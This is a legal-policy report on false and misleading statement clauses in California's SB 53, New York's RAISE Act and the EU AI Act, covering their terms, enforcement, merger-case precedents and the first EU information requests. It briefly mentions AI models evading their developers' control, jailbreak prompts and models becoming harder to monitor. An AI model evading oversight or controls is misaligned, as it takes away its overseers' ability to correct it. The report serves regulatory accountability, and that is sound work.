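# False and misleading statement provisions in enacted frontier AI laws

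## What the provisions forbid and the terms they use

A false-statement provision is a clause that penalises a developer for false or misleading statements. Such clauses appear in laws on frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that take the most computing power to train. California included one in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), and New York included a nearly identical one in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a narrower provision, under which companies that supply general-purpose models can be fined for giving wrong information to the authorities. All three laws also require developers to publish or report certain information, so a developer can break them by failing to disclose something as well as by making a misleading statement.

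Legislators wanted both because developers hold most of the facts about their models. A developer trains the model on computers it controls, runs most of the safety tests itself and decides which results to publish. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an expert group convened by the Governor, which said that frontier laboratories have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. The group drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A duty to publish would not have fully solved that problem on its own, because a cigarette maker required to issue reports could have issued falsely reassuring ones.

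In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public", in the words of his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also alleges in the complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent about the incident behind the suit. If the state is right, the statements it wants to punish also hide the evidence it needs.

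### The parts of a false-statement provision

Any provision on false or misleading statements has to address roughly the same questions. Suppose a developer writes on its website that outside biologists tested its newest model and found it gave no useful help in making a dangerous pathogen. Whether that statement breaks the law depends on how the provision answers the questions below.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
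|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Whose statements count | The developer's own post counts; a newspaper's summary of it does not. |
| Audience | Who must receive the statement | A public web page is enough in California and New York; the EU fines concern information supplied to authorities. |
| Subject | What the statement must be about | Help with a pathogen is a safety matter of the listed kind; skill at translation is not. |
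| Falsity | Whether the words depart from the facts | No biologist ever tested the model. |
| Misleading half-truth | Whether accurate words leave a false impression | Three biologists found no useful help, and the post omits a fourth who did. |
| Materiality | Whether the error matters to the people for whom the statement is made | A wrong test result matters to a regulator; a misspelt laboratory name does not. |
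| Mental element | What the speaker knew, intended or neglected | The author had read the fourth biologist's report, or never asked whether one existed. |
| Exception | Which false statements the law spares | The developer relied on a reputable laboratory's report and had no reason to doubt it. |
| Enforcer | Who can bring a case | The state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty; a customer who believed the post cannot. |
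| Penalty | What a breach costs | In California, up to $1 million per violation. |

Materiality is likely to cause the most argument. Both state clauses forbid a "materially false or misleading statement", but neither Act defines "materially". Lawyers will probably borrow the meaning used elsewhere in law, where a statement is material if it matters to the decisions of the people for whom it is made. They could still dispute whether those people are regulators, customers or the public, who do not all make the same decisions.

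The clauses in the state laws contain no word such as "knowingly". The speaker's state of mind matters through the good-faith exception, which protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception therefore doesn't protect an honest but careless author, or one who had respectable evidence but meant to deceive. The EU fines, by contrast, require intent or negligence.

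### The statutory terms

New York copied California's definitions almost word for word, so those in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) serve for both states. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

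The rules on false statements depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, but only a large one is also answerable for what it says about following its own safety framework. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, according to the full copy of the Act that the legal archive AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks California law but owes no penalty under the Act itself. The same is true under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

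Catastrophic risk is the term that sets the subject of the clause, and it is narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm feared must be large: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, with a material contribution from the way a frontier developer built, stored, used or deployed its model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

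- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. A developer could therefore publish a lie about how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice without violating this part of the clause.

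A frontier AI framework is the set of documented technical and organisational protocols by which a developer manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with one. It must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). If developers materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025). According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), providers of the riskiest models can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories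 must then supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, before or at deployment, and may include it in a system card, the longer technical document that usually accompanies a release. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company requires no public report. In California, however, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The false-statement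 clause does not limit the audience, so it would seem to cover a false summary sent to that office as much as a false blog post.

The EU uses a wider term, "general-purpose AI model", which *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) paraphrases as a model trained on broad data with significant computing power and able to perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and many general-purpose models fall below even that. The duties apply once a provider places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this generally includes building the model into the provider's own product and selling that product.

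### The general laws, and why legislators added specific ones

Other laws already prohibited some false statements by companies before the frontier AI laws were enacted. Section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them, and the Commission need not prove intent. Securities fraud rules, chiefly the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, cover false statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and they require proof of intent or recklessness. States also have general statutes, such as California's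 Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave all of these laws in place, since both add their duties to those under other laws.

Each of the federal rules, however, protects only federal officials, consumers or investors. The people whom a catastrophic incident would hurt may belong to none of these groups, and a developer can mislead them in a safety framework that few customers read and no investor relies on. A specific clause applies whether or not the people misled belong to one of these groups.

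Two months before SB 53 passed, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave a second reason, that making it a violation to lie about compliance with a framework means existing whistleblower protections apply to employees who report the lie. California's Act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the Act. Because a false safety statement violates the Act, an employee who reports one need not show that anyone is in danger. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft made this connection more directly by protecting employees who disclosed false or misleading statements about the management of "critical risk". New York's Act has no employee chapter, so staff there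 depend on whatever general whistleblower law already covers them.

Anthropic argued for a mild rule that would bind Anthropic itself. It wanted enforcement to concentrate on "purposeful misconduct" and asked only for a ban on lies about framework compliance. The enacted clauses go further: they cover statements about catastrophic risk generally and prohibit unreasonable statements as well as deliberate falsehoods.

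### Five tests of enforceability

A well-drafted prohibition may still be hard to use. The value of a false-statement provision depends on whether it covers the statement, whether anyone can detect the falsehood, whether the enforcer can prove its case, whether the penalty matters to the company, and whether the law will survive a court challenge.

Under the definitions above, a false or misleading statement can fall outside a provision because the developer is too small to penalise, the harm in question is too small to count as catastrophic, or the statement was made to the public and the law covers only statements made to authorities.

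False statements would probably go unpunished mostly because they are hard to detect. For example, a developer might claim that its model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* notes that an outsider would need the set of prompts, the written principles used to train the model, the scoring rules and a saved copy of the model to check this claim. Developers typically withhold the prompts and give no scoring rules.

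Even when all the documents are public, finding a misleading omission can take a line-by-line comparison. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. Across twelve pairs of versions, someone who read only those accounts would have missed 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count as disclosure. Changes that weakened a commitment went unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). The exact figures should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. An unannounced change is not in itself a false statement, but a changelog that lists the changes that strengthen commitments and omits those that weaken them looks much like a misleading half-truth.

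To prove a suspected violation, the enforcer then needs the internal test results and some way to answer a developer that pleads good faith. It helps modestly that developers who redact their published documents in California or New York must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A penalty's weight depends as much on the company's size as on the amount. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer becomes "large", and the biggest developers earn many times that threshold. The total could also depend on how a court counts violations, because one misleading sentence repeated in ten documents might be one violation or ten.

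Doubts about whether the provisions will survive mainly concern the state laws, which face constitutional free speech objections and which federal law may preempt, or override. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

These questions can reach court only once a provision is enforceable, and the dates differ. The EU adopted its Act on 13 June 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Early application of the AI Act*), and it entered into force on 1 August (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). The duties on general-purpose models followed a year later, but the EU delayed fines for their providers until August 2026 (European Union, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). California's Governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading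 artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's clause was still about six weeks from taking effect when California sued OpenAI.

| Law | Adopted | In force | False-statement provision enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
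| New York, RAISE Act | 2025; amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

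## The EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026: fines for wrong information given to authorities

The EU's fines cover only what companies tell the authorities, so they are narrower than the American provisions. They are also easier to enforce in one respect, because the authority knows what it asked and has the answer in writing.

### A 1% fine and a 3% fine

Article 99(5) of the AI Act sets fines for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to a notified body or a national competent authority in reply to a request. Notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, before those systems go on sale. National competent authorities are the regulators that each member state appoints to enforce the Act. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the fine can reach €7.5 million or, for an undertaking (a business), 1% of its worldwide turnover in the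 preceding financial year, whichever is higher.

Under Article 101(1)(b), the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier developers, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets a higher limit for these fines, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Some unofficial copies online wrongly give 1% for this fine too.

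| | Article 99(5) | Article 101(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can owe the fine | Anyone who answers an authority's request about an AI system | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Who receives the information | Notified bodies and national authorities; since July 2026 also the AI Office, for some AI systems | The Commission, acting through the AI Office |
| Ceiling | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
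| Turnover above which the percentage sets the ceiling | €750 million | €500 million |
| Intention or negligence | Affects the amount | Necessary for any fine |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* lists whether a violation was intentional or negligent among the criteria national authorities use to set the amount of a fine. Article 99(5) requires neither intent nor negligence for a fine, so on its wording an authority could fine a company for a blameless mistake. The fine would probably be light, though, and member states may require some fault in their own rules on penalties.

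For small companies, the maximum fine under Article 99(5) is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Article 101 has no such exception, so a start-up that provides a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million even if it earns less than that in a year. Its only protection from a ruinous fine is the requirement that fines be proportionate.

### What makes an answer wrong

Both fines cover omissions because they apply to "incomplete" information. In the earlier example, the developer leaves out the fourth biologist's findings. If the Commission asked for every outside biological test and the developer sent only three reports, the answer would be incomplete even if everything in it were true. If the Commission asked only for a general description of outside testing, the developer could argue that three examples were enough. The fine is therefore easier to impose when officials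 ask precise questions.

The Commission can fine a provider for giving wrong information either deliberately or through carelessness, for instance because the people who drafted a reply never checked it with the team that ran the tests. Article 91 of the Act, which covers requests for information, allows lawyers to answer for their clients but leaves the clients fully responsible for anything incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

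The Act has no good-faith exception like the one in California and New York. The negligence requirement gives providers some of the same protection, because a provider that checked its answer properly and was still mistaken has not been negligent and owes nothing under Article 101. The Act also has no materiality threshold, so a misspelt laboratory name is literally "incorrect information". Providers are protected from fines for such errors because the Commission can choose whether to fine and must consider the gravity of the infringement when it does.

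Article 101(1)(b) does not cover statements to the public, but other parts of the Act cover a few of them. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and publishing a false one might breach that duty. The Commission could then fine the provider under Article 101(1)(a), which covers infringements of the Act's other rules on these models and carries the same maximum fine. The Act does not require developers to publish system cards or safety blog posts, so the Commission would first have to ask the developer whether a claim in one was accurate, and could then fine it for a false answer.

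### Whether the Commission has to ask first

Article 99(5) applies only to information given "in reply to a request". Article 101(1)(b) is less clear about whether a request must come first. This matters because providers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send safety frameworks, reports on their models and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office without waiting for a request. If the fine requires a prior request, it does not cover false statements in those documents.

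The clause covers a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or one that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second part does not mention a request. Since the legislators included the words "in reply to a request" in Article 99(5), a court could infer that they left them out of Article 101 on purpose.

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, give this broader reading some support. They require a provider that responds to the Commission's preliminary findings to give information that is correct, complete and not misleading. Such a response is not a reply to a request under Article 91, and the regulation sets no penalty of its own for a false one. Unless Article 101(1)(b) covers more than replies to such requests, a provider could break this duty without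 risking a fine for it.

Two better arguments support the narrower reading. First, Article 91 requires the Commission to warn the provider, in every request, of the fines in Article 101 for wrong information. That warning makes most sense if the fines apply to replies. Second, the half of the clause about wrong information also specifies no recipient, so without the link to a request it would literally cover wrong information given to a customer or a newspaper, which legislators can hardly have meant. Some limit has to come from the context, and the nearest context is the request in the first half of the same sentence.

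The narrower reading therefore looks somewhat stronger, especially because this is a penalty and companies are entitled to know in advance what they can be punished for. The Commission can still largely avoid the problem. Article 91 lets it request the documentation that providers must draw up under the Act, so it can ask a provider to resend or confirm a report that arrived unasked. If the provider does so, any falsehood in the report becomes part of a reply. The Commission could also argue that a false incident report fails to satisfy the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which would allow a fine under Article 101(1)(a). On the narrower reading, a provider that sends a false report and corrects it as soon as someone asks would still escape the fine for wrong information.

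### From request to fine

Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold an informal exchange with the provider, which Article 91 calls a structured dialogue. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn about the fines. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its work.

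The law sets no minimum time for a reply. The Commission sets the deadline case by case and may extend it if the provider gives reasons before it expires. The reply must come from people authorized to represent the company, or from its lawyers, and must carry a qualified electronic signature. The signature makes it somewhat harder for the company to claim later that a junior employee sent the answer without permission.

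Article 92 lets the Commission check a provider's reply by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can require access to source code and model weights, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the preceding 12 months.

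These powers are strong for checking claims about how a model behaves. If a provider replied that its model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, the Commission could run its own prompts against the model and compare the results. The powers are much less useful for checking claims about the past. The Commission needs documents or a witness to establish whether a fourth biologist examined an earlier version in March, or whether a safety team objected to a release, because no test of a model can show either.

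The Commission may open formal proceedings if it suspects a breach, but it can use its powers to investigate before opening them. It then sends the provider preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts that the provider names can see most of the rest of the file on confidential terms.

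The Commission sets any fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must keep the fine proportionate and take account of commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation gives a method for calculating the amount. Freshfields observed that the criteria are less detailed than those for AI systems, which makes the fines harder to predict. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

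The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day of the conduct, not from when it discovers the falsehood. If a provider sent one false reply and then kept quiet, the period would presumably start when it sent the reply, unless its later silence counts as continuing the infringement. Each further step in the investigation, including a new request for information, restarts the five years, up to ten years in total. The period also pauses while a case about the Commission's decision is before the Court. Once a decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

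Besides fining a developer for a false answer, the Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For a developer hiding a serious breach, reopened proceedings may be a greater threat than the fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify how the Act is applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its publication date as 24 July. The regulation came into force three days later. It did not change Articles 91 or 101, but it extended the lower fine to a new set of answers, many of which frontier developers will give.

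The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one example. The text also puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A false reply to the AI Office about one of these systems now carries the fine in Article 99(5). A company therefore risks a fine of 3% of its turnover for giving the AI Office a false answer about a model, but 1% for a false answer about the product built on it.

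That boundary will probably cause disputes. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model returns, and a developer can change them without changing the model. If the AI Office asked how a company blocks requests for help with pathogens, and the company described a filter it had switched off, the company would have an obvious reason to say the question concerned the product. Officials can reduce this risk by stating in each request that it is made under Article 91.

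The Omnibus also distinguishes simple requests for information about AI systems from requests made by formal decision, which companies must answer. A company may decline a simple request, but if it answers, the information must be correct and not misleading. The warning that must accompany a simple request does not mention incomplete answers, but the clause imposing the fines covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to any request. This leaves it uncertain whether the AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete voluntary answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the office can fine only voluntary answers that are incorrect or misleading.

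The ceiling is lower for these systems, but the AI Office has better means of finding the truth about them. It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations on the spot. It can also impose daily penalties until a company obeys a formal decision requesting information. The rules on models include no power to search offices. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its provisions on setting amounts, but gives the Commission no express power to impose them on model providers. The inspection power for systems may be of limited use in practice, because it applies only within the EU and the largest developers keep most of their staff and records in the United States.

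### How the Commission punished false answers in merger cases

Nobody has yet tested Article 101(1)(b) in court, but the Commission has long experience with a very similar rule. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for its approval. If they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect or misleading information, the Commission can fine them up to 1% of their turnover. It has fined three well-known companies under this rule since 2017.

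Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match users' Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, first in the form notifying the merger and again in reply to a request for information. Two years later WhatsApp announced new terms of service under which it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that such matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. It found Facebook at least negligent and in May 2017 fined it €110 million (case M.8228, *Facebook/WhatsApp*), half for the notification form and half for the reply. Facebook cooperated and admitted the infringement. The merger approval stood because the Commission had not relied on the false statement alone.

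In January 2017, General Electric notified the European Commission of its plan to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades (case M.8436). It wrongly said that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. A third party gave the Commission information showing that General Electric was already offering customers a turbine about twice as powerful. The company withdrew its notification and filed a corrected one within weeks, but the Commission still fined it €52 million in April 2019. The Commission treated the mistake as negligent because General Electric should have known how relevant the information was.

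In May 2021 the European Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, €7.5 million for failing to disclose a research project while the Commission was reviewing its takeover by the German company Merck (case M.8181). Merck had offered to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to satisfy the Commission's concerns about competition, and the project was closely connected with that part. Sigma-Aldrich left the project out of the document proposing the sale and out of its replies to two requests for information. The Commission regarded these three infringements as intentional or at least negligent. The omission came to light only after the Commission had approved the merger in 2015.

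Three features of these decisions should carry over to AI. The Commission treated Facebook as knowing what its staff knew, so a developer could hardly defend a false reply by showing that its safety researchers never spoke to its lawyers. The Commission also did not need to show that the false information did harm. It fined Facebook even though the approval stood, and General Electric even though the company corrected the record before any approval. Finally, it counted each false document as a separate infringement, so a developer that repeated one false test result in three replies might owe three fines, though proportionality would limit the total.

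The difference in wording matters most for documents that nobody requested. The Merger Regulation expressly lists false information in notifications, separately from false replies, but the AI Act does not expressly mention reports that a provider sends unasked. The Facebook and Sigma-Aldrich cases involved both notifications and replies, while the General Electric case involved only a notification. If the narrower reading of Article 101(1)(b) is right, the Commission could not use that provision to fine an AI developer in a case like General Electric's.

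False replies are also likely to be harder to discover than in merger cases, which involve rivals, customers and buyers of divested businesses who know the market and often gain from correcting the record. General Electric's customers, for example, had seen the offer for the larger turbine. No comparable group sees a developer's internal safety tests. The closest substitutes are employees, outside evaluators and the companies that build products on the model. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office and national authorities now have a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for detecting a false reply, because an employee may be the only person outside management who can compare the reply with the facts.

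The merger statements were also easier to contradict than many statements about AI safety. Whether General Electric was developing a larger turbine was a question of fact. A reply that "we consider the remaining risk acceptable" is a judgement, and the Commission would have to show that the provider did not hold it or had no proper basis for it. Wrong answers would be easier to prove if the Commission asked about numbers, dates and names than if it asked whether safeguards are adequate.

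### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these as covering requests for information, access to models, corrective measures and fines. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission might still be able to fine a provider now for a false reply about one of these older models, because the reply itself is the infringement. However, the provider could object that the Commission can request information only to assess compliance, and that there is no compliance to assess until the duties are binding.

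The first formal requests went out within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right for the first requests if Euractiv had reported them three days earlier.

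Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of some of "the most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. It also asked how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 developers how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

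Most of the safety questions concern practices and records, which the Commission cannot check by testing a model. But outside evaluators know what access they received, so they can contradict a false answer to the question about their access.

The requests did not go to every provider because, Virkkunen told Euractiv, the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. On the narrower reading of Article 101(1)(b), a provider could be fined under that clause for a false answer to a formal request, but not for a false answer to the same question asked informally before August. The Commission may therefore want formal confirmation even from companies that have cooperated.

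Sources differ on how binding the August requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In merger control, and under the Omnibus rules on AI systems, that phrase means the company may decline to answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", so Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to reply, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not replying. The title makes little difference for false answers, because even in merger control a false answer to a simple request can lead to a fine, as it did for Facebook. It could matter for omissions, because under the Merger Regulation the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer only if it requested the information by formal decision.

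By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had replied and that the recipients included Chinese firms. It said the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Euractiv had linked the figure of 30 to the copyright requests. Arab 48 added that a request does not in itself mean the Commission has found a breach.

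*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

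Such incidents may reveal that a developer gave the Commission wrong information, as WhatsApp's new terms of service did in the Facebook case. Suppose a developer told the Commission in writing in September that it isolates its test systems from the internet, and an incident later showed that it had known of a gap. The Commission would then have a dated answer and an event that contradicts it. The fine also suits questions about the number of incidents, because an answer that omits one is incomplete, and the developer cannot defend the omission as a matter of opinion.

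The Commission's AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate models, but some campaigners doubt that it can find false answers without more staff and computers. Uuk also reports an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urged it to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

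No fine or formal finding of wrong information under Article 101 appears to have become public by early December 2026. It is too early to treat this as evidence of weakness, because the shortest interval between a false statement and a fine in the merger cases was 27 months, for General Electric. The interval for Sigma-Aldrich was about six years. At General Electric's pace, a developer that sent the Commission a false reply in September 2026 would be fined in December 2028.

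## California, 2024 to 2025: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the false-statement clause of SB 53

The EU's fines mostly apply to answers to officials' questions, while California's clause also covers statements a developer volunteers, on its website or anywhere else. Legislators adopted the clause only after abandoning a more traditional requirement that a company officer sign a sworn certificate that the company has obeyed the law.

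### Compliance statements under SB 1047

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. An early draft, reproduced by the legislative archive LegiPlex, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A later draft, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, kept the perjury penalty.

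The perjury provision became one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that critics claimed any mistake in a developer's safety paperwork could send someone to jail, a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator helped to spread. This was an exaggeration. Perjury in California requires a willful statement on a material matter that the speaker knows to be false, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it.

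Legislators removed the perjury penalty anyway in August 2024. Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would send the Attorney General "statements" of compliance instead of "certifications", and that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would still apply. Supporters described the change as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. But the same amendments limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a false compliance statement that hurt nobody would usually have carried no penalty under the bill.

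The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), still required a senior officer to sign a statement every year. The officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and the contact details of any outsiders they relied on. These details would have given an investigator who doubted the statement an initial list of documents and witnesses. The bill also prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports.

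SB 1047 also contained a weak ban on misleading statements, placed in its section on whistleblowers. It would have barred developers from making "false or materially misleading statements" about their safety protocols in a way that violated state competition and business law or any other provision of state law, so it covered only statements that were already unlawful. Its main practical effect would have been to let employees report such statements through an anonymous internal channel.

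The Legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (LegiPlex, 2024). He objected that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

### How SB 53 changed before the Governor signed it

Wiener rewrote SB 53 around transparency after the expert group reported in June 2025. The July version would have prohibited developers from making false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It would not have made developers liable for harm their models caused.

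Amendments of 5 September gave the clause its final form. They added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty and removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists these changes as concessions to the bill's opponents.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 before 5 September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
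| Ban on misleading safety statements | Only where another law already forbade them | Yes | Yes |
| Good-faith exception | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations; only for harm or imminent risk | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | From 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

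The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for the largest developers from $100 million to $500 million and created a tier of smaller frontier developers with lighter duties. A company with $300 million in revenue therefore went from a possible $10 million penalty to none.

The changes were large enough for the Assembly to send the bill back to committee, as the chair explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). At the committee's hearing on 11 September, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each. The Senate approved the final text two days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The process was hasty, and the committee's analysis gives the good-faith exception only a line or two and doesn't explain what makes a statement "reasonable under the circumstances", so courts will have little evidence of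 what legislators meant.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They told legislators that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The final Act has no such grace period. The good-faith exception partly addresses the complaint, but it covers only statements, so a developer that publishes its transparency report late cannot rely on it.

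### What the clause covers

Section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code contains two prohibitions:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about its management of that risk.
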